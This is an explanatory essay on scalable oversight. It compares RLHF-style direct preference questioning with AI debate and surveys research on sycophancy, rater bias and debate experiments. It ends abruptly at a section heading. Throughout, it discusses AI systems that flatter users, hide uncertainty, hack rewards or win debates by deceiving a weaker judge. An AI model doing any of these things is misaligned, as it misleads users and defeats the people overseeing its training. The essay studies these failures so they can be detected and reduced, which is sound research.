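# Debate and direct questioning as ways to learn from a human judge

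## What the two methods are and why both depend on the judge

Direct questioning and debate are two ways of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system on human judgement. In direct questioning, people say which of two answers or actions is better, and developers train the system to produce what people prefer. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a person, and the training rewards the one the person favours. The person is the *judge* in both methods, although in some experiments a weaker AI model takes that role. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that direct questioning could train modern neural networks. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and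 Askell (2019) compared what each method demands of the judge.

### Why developers ask people instead of writing rules

Both methods start from the premise that values are hard to write down. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of the principle "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand violates it, but pushing someone to the ground to save them from an oncoming car does not. Most people can easily tell such cases apart, but a programmer would have to specify how to recognise harm and when it is justified, for every situation the system might encounter.

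Applying values also depends on facts. A rule that mentions gender needs software that recognises gender, and Irving and Askell cite tests in which commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. No single set of rules would suit every culture or legal system.

A system can satisfy a rough rule without doing what its designer wants. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designer could write a simple reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, but the robot may then score well without making anything the designer would call scrambled egg. The designer would still recognise a good scrambled egg. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. So developers collect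 human judgments of particular cases and let the system infer the pattern.

### From a question to a training signal

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, an AI system played video games or moved a simulated robot, and contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip of each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It gives each moment of behaviour a score, and the scores in a clip add up to a total, R. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

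P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If one clip leads by a point, the predicted chance that the person will prefer it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the AI system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly, and people compare new clips of its behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for scoring.

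The procedure allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This accounts for slips but not for systematic errors, which people make repeatedly and in the same direction, because the reward model cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared preference.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For chatbots, the human judge compares two written answers instead of two clips. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI model does the comparing. The term comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a language model chose the less harmful of two answers and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. RLAIF has since become a default method. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels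 are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias.

Debate replaces the bare comparison with a game. Irving and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
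5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes each system better at winning.

Because human time is expensive, the debate proposal includes training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, much as the reward model stands in for the contractors. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a variant of debate in which one AI system solves a mathematics problem and a *critic* system looks for flaws and argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker AI model judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The only other parts of the reward are penalties for format and length. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, not in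 the debate training. A debater therefore learns to persuade this judge, and learns to be honest only to the extent that honesty persuades it.

### A debate about a holiday

Irving and Askell illustrate debate with an AI assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. The traveller is the judge and knows their own tastes, but has limited knowledge of the destinations. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. The traveller likes warm weather and leans towards Bali, but Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. This seems to rule out Bali, so the traveller now favours Alaska. Blue replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and the traveller chooses Bali.

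The traveller still chooses Bali after the debate, but now has a better reason. Asked directly, they would have said Bali without considering the passport. If there had been no expedited service, that answer would have been wrong, and Red's objection would have corrected it. The traveller did not need to think of the passport or the expedited service, only to follow each point once a debater had raised it.

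The exchange could have gone differently. Red might have said that Bali is too hot, Blue that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Red that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January. The possible exchanges form a large tree, and the judge sees one path through it. Irving and Askell argue that one path can be enough if the debaters are good at predicting which lines of argument will win. Red will then have chosen its strongest objection, so if that one fails, the others would have failed too. But if Red overlooks the one objection that rules out Bali, Bali wins anyway. Irving and Askell accept that answers get worse when debaters cannot think of the important arguments.

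### Four reasons why direct answers go wrong

If people answered every question about their values accurately, the only problems left would be technical ones in machine learning. Irving and Askell give four reasons to expect some answers to be inaccurate.

People have biases in both reasoning and ethics, such as favouring their own group. A quick answer mostly reflects intuition, when we would also like some deliberation. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gives the example that how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

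People also lack the knowledge to answer some questions. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law, and other questions span more fields than any one person knows.

Human judges also have limited reasoning capacity. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can compute the best move in a hard position, and nobody can design the best transit system for a city in a short time without help.

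The last reason is that what is correct sometimes depends on the practices of a particular community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The correct amount may be whatever their community expects, say at least half. An experimenter could find this out by asking earlier players how much one *should* return, but not by asking them how much most people *do* return.

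Irving and Askell hold that a right answer still exists in all four cases. It is roughly the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases corrected, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Debate helps more in some of these cases than in others. A debater can supply a missing fact or break up a long calculation, but can only point out a bias, which the judge must then be willing to give up.

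### The comparison of 2019

Irving and Askell noted that with both methods, whether the trained system behaves as people want depends on how well the judge reasons. But only debate could yield correct answers that the judge would not have reached without help, because a judge may be able to check an argument that they could never have come up with.

Direct questioning is limited by what the judge can recognise as good without assistance, which can include things the judge cannot do. A person can pick the better of a robot's two attempts at a backflip without being able to steer the robot through one. Debate is meant to extend what the judge can recognise. Irving and colleagues base this hope on a claim they treat as open to test, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a particular judge finds the lie more convincing than its refutation, training will favour the lie. Irving and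 Askell therefore conjecture that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms the result below it.

### What experiments compare debate with

Experiments on whether debate helps a judge have compared it with several baselines, and much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from which one they used.

The simplest baseline is the judge's accuracy without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a weaker AI model choose between two possible answers to a question. When the question was about an article, they tested the model both with and without the article, which gave debate two very different baselines to beat.

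Developers more often need the judge to rate one answer that an AI system has already given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treat this as the closest match to an ordinary AI judge in training and distinguish it from solving the task. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles on its own, while the stronger model that it judged solved 62.5%. A judge that called all the stronger model's answers correct without reading them would be right about 62% of the time, so comparing its accuracy with the 12.5% would wrongly suggest a large gain.

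A different approach is to ask judges what they believe before and after the debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did this with people who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set up their study so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. The starting figure is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and it partly reflects how the researchers balanced the group, so the 16-point gain does not carry over to judges with other starting beliefs.

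The remaining baseline is *consultancy*, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the system has learned to sound right whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Everyday systems do not argue for the wrong answer half of the time, however, so some researchers use *open consultancy*, where the AI system defends the answer it thinks is correct. Others use *double consultancy*, where the judge reads independent answers from two systems that never respond to each other, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for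 Scalable Oversight* (2026).

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time, and accepts a consultant's answer in 80% of sessions, whether or not the answer is right. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right in 80% of sessions when the consultant is right and 20% when it is wrong, or 50% overall. A debate that raised this judge's accuracy to 65% would beat consultancy by 15 points but still do worse than leaving the judge alone. Suppose instead that the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as the consultants of Kenton and colleagues were in 2024 on text tasks with no hidden article. The judge is then right about 70% of the time, despite being no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

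The real results show the same gap between baselines. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but had little or no advantage over an unaided judge on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They thought consultancy was a weak baseline. In the human experiment of Carro and colleagues, judges in the consultancy group finished at 48.75%, so debate led consultancy by about 9 points, compared with a 16-point gain over the judges' own earlier beliefs.

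Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they had not read, and reported 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy. The stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judges began within five points of even odds, so asking them directly would have given accuracy close to chance, well below the accuracy after debate. But every annotator with unlimited time to read the story had answered these questions correctly. The judges lacked the text, so the result doesn't show whether debate makes up for weaker reasoning.

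Some people favor asking the judge directly, because arguments add work and risk when the debaters know no more than the judge. Supporters of debate reply that AI systems will increasingly know more than the judge, and that a judge can follow an argument without having been able to find it. Others distrust debate with weak judges because training rewards whatever argument wins, and the winning argument may be the one that best exploits the judge's mistakes.

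## The case for asking directly

Asking a judge directly takes little of the judge's time, and the judge doesn't need to know how the system learns from the answer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, reports that Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on as little as 1% of their system's actions. Debate takes longer because the judge has to read a whole exchange before giving one verdict. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore collect far more quick comparisons than verdicts on debates.

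Direct questioning also doesn't expose the judge to a second system trained to persuade them. A rater compares two answers without hearing arguments about which to choose. The system that writes the answers is still rewarded for pleasing the rater, so it may learn to write answers that look better than they are. But the rater doesn't also have to resist an opponent rewarded for making a good answer look bad.

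### When a direct answer is enough

Irving and Askell favour studying debate but concede that it is sometimes unnecessary. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, one of their conditions for a useful debate experiment is that the debaters know more than the judge, since "otherwise asking direct questions is enough". Similarly, they note that the holiday debate could end once Alaska and Bali had both been named if the traveller could reliably choose between them.

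The size of this concession depends on what counts as knowing more. Debaters who have read an article know more than a judge who hasn't. In chess, the judge sees the same board as the players, but a strong player knows which move is better and the judge may not. If knowledge includes the results of reasoning, direct questions are enough only when the judge could reach the right answer alone in the time available.

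Many everyday comparisons are of this kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions under which a rater's choice is a sound measurement: raters agree on what they are judging, their views are stable, and the question doesn't distort those views. They think comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet all three. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and averaging removes it.

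In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers pairs of texts in which one text answered a different request from the one on the screen. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. Agreement between crowdworkers on whether a system had refused to answer was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.64 on whether a text contained factual errors, which takes more effort to check.

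### How choices become scores

To turn such choices into a reward, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of clips. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, it can take this shorter form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every answer changes nothing. Solving for that difference shows what a reward model learns from a given split of opinion:

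r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A 73% preference corresponds to a lead of about one point, because 0.73 / 0.27 is about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A 60% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points.

The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, A stands two points above C, and the model predicts that 88% would prefer A to C. This is part of why direct questioning requires fewer human comparisons. The prediction assumes that some set of scores fits people's preferences, but none does if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the model as an approximation to a complex process, without claiming that human values are literally single numbers.

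*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts statistical results showing that fitting scores to people's recorded choices recovers the true scores if the choices follow the formula. But the "true" scores here are the ones that produced the choices, even if those choices were mistaken. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that figure from about 0.2 points to about 0.02, giving a more precise estimate of the raters' mistake without correcting it.

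### What more judges can and cannot repair

Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that describes the same effect for votes. Suppose that 101 judges answer a question with two options, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. With 11 such judges, it is right about 75% of the time. The best argument for asking more people is that mediocre judges can be excellent as a group.

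If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time, and a larger group would be right even less often.

A judge's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth, which contains a trap that catches most people. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 101 judges will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the traps, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding more judges won't change that. The other 20% is systematic error, and looking for disagreement won't reveal it, because large crowds give the same wrong answer every time.

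Training can have a similar effect to a large vote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard description of training, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × r) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The answer's reward is r, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high reward. If a system at first gives the right and the wrong answer equally often, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time, the trained system gives the wrong answer 60% of the time with β at 1, about 88% with β at 5, and about 98% with β at 10.

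The effect is weaker when the system rarely gave the wrong answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same raters and a β of 5 would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result for a reward model trained on unlimited data, so the bias in their analysis comes from the raters' preferences, and more labels would not remove it.

### Do people prefer agreement to correction?

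The best-studied candidate for a shared mistake is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a system's tendency to agree when it should not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in human choices. They had a language model label how the answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 pairs from a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

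To give raters a harder task, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had an AI system write convincing answers that endorsed each one and others that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Sharma and colleagues also tried majority votes, and concluded that non-expert feedback alone might not be enough to remove sycophancy. Flattery cannot fully explain the raters' mistakes, since they were not the people who held the misconceptions, and some of them couldn't tell which answer was true.

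People also like agreement when they receive it themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations, and they trusted the sycophantic system more. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that raters are most biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, because an answer that agrees with the prompt then agrees with the rater.

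One study tested existing reward models on questions to which it added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a hesitant suggestion of the wrong answer. For each question, it generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of attempts made the system more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. These scores came from reward models, so they don't show that human raters would have made the same mistakes on those prompts.

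A larger study of the human choices themselves gives a milder picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved agreement, such as confirming a true claim, from agreement where the user needed correcting. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AI systems, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. This gap was often largest where the user was right.

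When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena raters preferred agreement by 23.4 points and raters in the Anthropic data by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters preferred disagreement by 2.3. So people don't always prefer flattery, and much of the agreement they reward is appropriate. But relying on direct answers is risky because, on the same type of question, the learned reward may favour correcting the user or agreeing with them, depending on which group supplied the comparisons.

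### Do people prefer confidence to accuracy?

Raters may also mistake a confident tone for knowledge. Hosking and colleagues gave AI systems hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. To estimate which errors were really there, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. Texts that people found more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may just sound more assertive.

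The bias may be more a dislike of hedging than a preference for confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the answers human raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), but that raters tended to reject answers that expressed doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training on such scores rewards a system for hiding its uncertainty, even when admitting it would help the user. The problem persists in newer reward models, although *One Bias After Another* (2026) reduced it by correcting the models afterwards.

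People also don't always prefer the kind of help that makes them most accurate. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI system to phrase its help to people who were evaluating information. The participants' favourite style produced no reliable gain in accuracy, and the style that improved accuracy most ranked only in the middle of their preferences. Training the system on those preferences would have moved it away from the most useful style.

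### Better answers without a debate

All this evidence comes from people answering the questions that researchers happened to ask. Developers can try to get better answers with the same method, and the voting arithmetic implies that improvements matter most on questions where each judge is right less than half the time. Raising each judge's accuracy from 45% to 55% on such a question makes a large crowd's majority usually right instead of usually wrong, and gives the correct answer the higher reward. Raising it from 60% to 65% hardly changes the crowd's verdict, which was already nearly always right.

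The easiest way to improve judges' answers is to word the questions more clearly. Some people reason better about "10 people in 100" than about "a 10% chance", so Irving and Askell suggest switching to forms of question that people are known to answer reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters may also interpret the same word differently, with "helpful" meaning informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. A better definition will reveal this misunderstanding, but repeating the question won't, because each rater may answer consistently for years.

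Sharma and colleagues tried a version of this on the reward model used to train Claude 2, an AI system from Anthropic. Before the model scored an answer, they added a passage in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. They then generated 4,096 answers to each misconception from a system instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the answer with the highest score. The added request led to somewhat more truthful choices, though asking for the truth gives a judge no new information about what is true. A perfect judge would have done much better. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the answers it chose were sycophantic, against about 75% with the ordinary reward model.

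Giving judges more time should help with questions they can work out but tend to answer on instinct. It also means fewer answers for the same money. Suppose doubling the time per question raises each judge's accuracy from 45% to 55% and cuts the number of judges from 101 to 51. The majority's accuracy then rises from about 16% to about 76%. If the judges would have been right 60% of the time anyway, the extra time helps very little. Nobody has yet measured which case real raters are closer to. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the value of extra time as an open question, along with the value of giving more weight to confident raters and of letting raters talk before they decide.

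Smaller questions can raise the limit further, because a judge may be able to check every step of an answer that is too long to judge as a whole. Suppose an answer has ten steps and a judge is right about each one 95% of the time. One judge will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If five judges vote on each step and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right on all ten about 99% of the time. This requires someone to find the steps, and the judges must not tend to make the same mistake on any of them.

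Hosking and colleagues found that when people gave one overall score, a refusal to answer lowered it far more than a factual error did, so a single question about quality partly hid the errors. Asking separately about factual errors revealed them, but an assertive tone misled the crowdworkers on this question. They also marked texts as less factual when the texts merely answered the wrong request, possibly because a bad first impression affected their other ratings. Hosking and colleagues expect that precise instructions, several examples and training for knowledgeable raters would partly reduce this effect.

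Choosing raters more carefully can change the results a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Consistent raters can still be wrong, and there was no independent record of the right verdicts, so these figures don't show that the remaining raters were right more often.

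Better-informed raters address the cause more directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies for fluent but wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues deliberately denied their raters internet access, and raters who could look up a misconception would presumably do better. Developers could also adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a system more sycophantic, but the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so someone has to identify those prompts first.

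Expert raters can check answers that non-experts can't, but they cost more per answer and their knowledge also has limits. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. When an AI system knows more than any available group of experts, asking the experts directly gets only their best guess. To do better, developers have to give the judge help, which can range from a single critique by another AI system to a full debate, and the judge then has to decide how far to trust that help.

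## The case for debate: checking arguments the judge could not have found

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the idea that judging a dispute takes less ability than answering the question. Their first example is the board game Go. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, can propose a move that a beginner can't evaluate. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with its best countermove, and the two can play until the game ends. The beginner then only has to count the score. If both copies play well, the result is evidence about the original move, even though the beginner understood none of the moves that followed.

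Arguments in words can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to software. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder defends it by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can quickly check which version is in use without having read the rest of the code.

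### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Arithmetic shows why debate can work, because every step is exact. Suppose a judge can add two numbers but not a list of 1,024. A debater claims the list adds up to 50,300, when the true total is 50,000. The debater must give a subtotal for each half, say 24,000 for the first 512 numbers and 26,300 for the last 512, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to 50,300. The opponent then challenges one half, and the debater must split that half the same way.

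If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is also wrong. The opponent knows the real subtotals and challenges a wrong one each time, so the disputed part of the list shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten splits to a single number. The debater might now claim that the 700th number is 341. The judge looks at the list, sees 41, and gives the win to the opponent. Spreading the error over many numbers would not have saved the debater, because the opponent would still have reached one of the wrong numbers. A debater who gave the right total and the right subtotals would win, because the last number would match the list whichever halves the opponent challenged.

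The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing the 1,023 additions needed to add up the whole list. Doubling the length of the list adds one split, so a list of about a million numbers needs 20. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a very large limit. At the end, the judge tests whether a single number is prime.

The method depends heavily on the opponent's skill. An opponent who guessed each time which half to challenge would find a single wrong number in only one of 1,024 debates on average. The judge must also decide by the rules and not by which total seems more plausible, because looking up one number reveals almost nothing about the other 1,023. The result is evidence about the total only because a competent opponent would have led the debate to an error if there had been one.

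### What P, NP and PSPACE measure

Irving and colleagues generalise this example with complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the computation they require grows with their size. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square. Whether 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000 is a question in P.

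The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. An example is whether a driver can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 miles. Finding a short enough route may take an enormous search, but anyone who has a route can check it by adding up the distances.

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, because the loser of any single game could have played differently. Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

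To connect these classes with training, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If H has to answer a question q alone, it can only handle questions in P. Now suppose that an AI system offers a supporting argument x, and H only has to check it. The answer is "yes" if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

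This is the definition of NP. It corresponds to training a system on a person's judgement of its answers, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Debate adds an opponent, who looks for a reply y that makes H reject the argument. The first debater can now win only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. More rounds let debate answer harder questions, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. The judge still runs H only once, on one path through the tree of possible debates.

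According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play leads to the right answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake and runs a program suited to the problem. A person comes close to being such a judge when the last step is simple and the rules are clear, as in counting the score in Go, but is much further from it when weighing evidence or interpreting a vague concept. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, debate with a weak judge can be limited only by the debaters' ability and the quality of their training.

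Irving and colleagues also consider how a person might judge unfamiliar material. Two debaters disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One claims to have found its first mistake, which narrows the dispute to a single inference. The debaters agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. The judge can conclude that there is only one such object without knowing what any of these terms mean. Because the critic named this step as the first mistake, they can't then switch to another. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find the example unsettling, and ask whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand.

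### Convincing arguments and correct ones

Even the comparison with NP may be too generous to human judges. In that comparison, H checks every step of a proof, but a person may accept a long argument because it is fluent. Suppose a judge approves any delivery route described as "environmentally friendly" without adding up the distances. A system trained to win this judge's approval would learn to use the phrase, however long the route was. When only one side argues, training finds the most convincing argument, which need not be a proof.

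Debate gives an opponent a reason to point out the problem. The opponent can say that the route is 1,200 miles long, and a judge who ignored the distances at first may then check them. But if the extra rounds mostly correct the judge's mistakes, fewer are left for solving harder problems, and debate with people may gain less than the comparison with PSPACE suggests.

The corrections also have to end. If every true statement has a false rebuttal that convinces the judge, the debaters can keep overturning each other and whoever speaks last wins. Honesty has an advantage only if true arguments eventually reach a point that no false reply can make the judge doubt. Irving and colleagues suggest testing this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still switching sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

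Some of their other replies rely on the rules of the game. A lawyer has to argue for the client, but these debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by showing that one of the opponent's claims is false, without answering all the others. This keeps debates short, but the judge may still believe an emotionally powerful claim after the opponent has shown that another one was misleading. The rule also works poorly for some arguments, such as those that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters making these arguments state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a piece only if that confidence was overstated.

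A debater may also answer that nobody can settle the question in the time available, but must defend that answer like any other. Without this option, a question that is too hard might always end in a misleading answer. If the option is too easy to use, debaters will claim ignorance about everything.

Irving and colleagues admit that rewarding an AI system for being as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that systems trained without an opponent also learn to fool whatever scores them, and that rewarding both debaters for appearing honest would be worse, because they could agree on the same lie. These replies show that other methods share the risk, but they don't show that the honest side will win. Whether it does depends partly on the debaters being equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. Using the same neural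 network for both sides would make them equally strong.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested whether honesty wins in a game without language, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in another version. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

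The judge was a neural network classifier that the researchers had already trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had access to the judge's scores for them. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest side won for 88.9% of the images when the six pixels came from a debate. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

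Choosing the pixels by debate accounts for only part of this rise, because the classifier picked between just the two named digits after a debate but from all ten when it saw random pixels. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the classifier chose wrongly from all ten.

| How the judge saw the pixels and chose | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, choice of ten digits | 59.4% | 48.2% |
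| Debate, choice of ten digits | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, choice of two named digits | 88.9% | 85.2% |

With ten digits to choose from in both cases, debate raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 points with four. Making the liar name a digit in advance accounted for the rest of the gain, because the liar could no longer change its claim to suit the revealed pixels. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels, ten digits and the honest debater moving first, the honest side won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

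Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The debaters could only reveal pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains why these lies worked.

The experiment shows that an honest side can have an advantage when the judge sees only a small part of the evidence. It provides little evidence about whether people can judge arguments. Its debaters can choose misleading pixels but can't invent them, while debaters who argue in sentences can make false claims. The classifier acting as judge also has no opinions about the subject that a debater could appeal to.

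Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try debate. Two players argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would also be green above or below that spot, and the argument continues until it reaches a pixel that settles the question. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they did not report success rates.

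### Debaters with limited computing power

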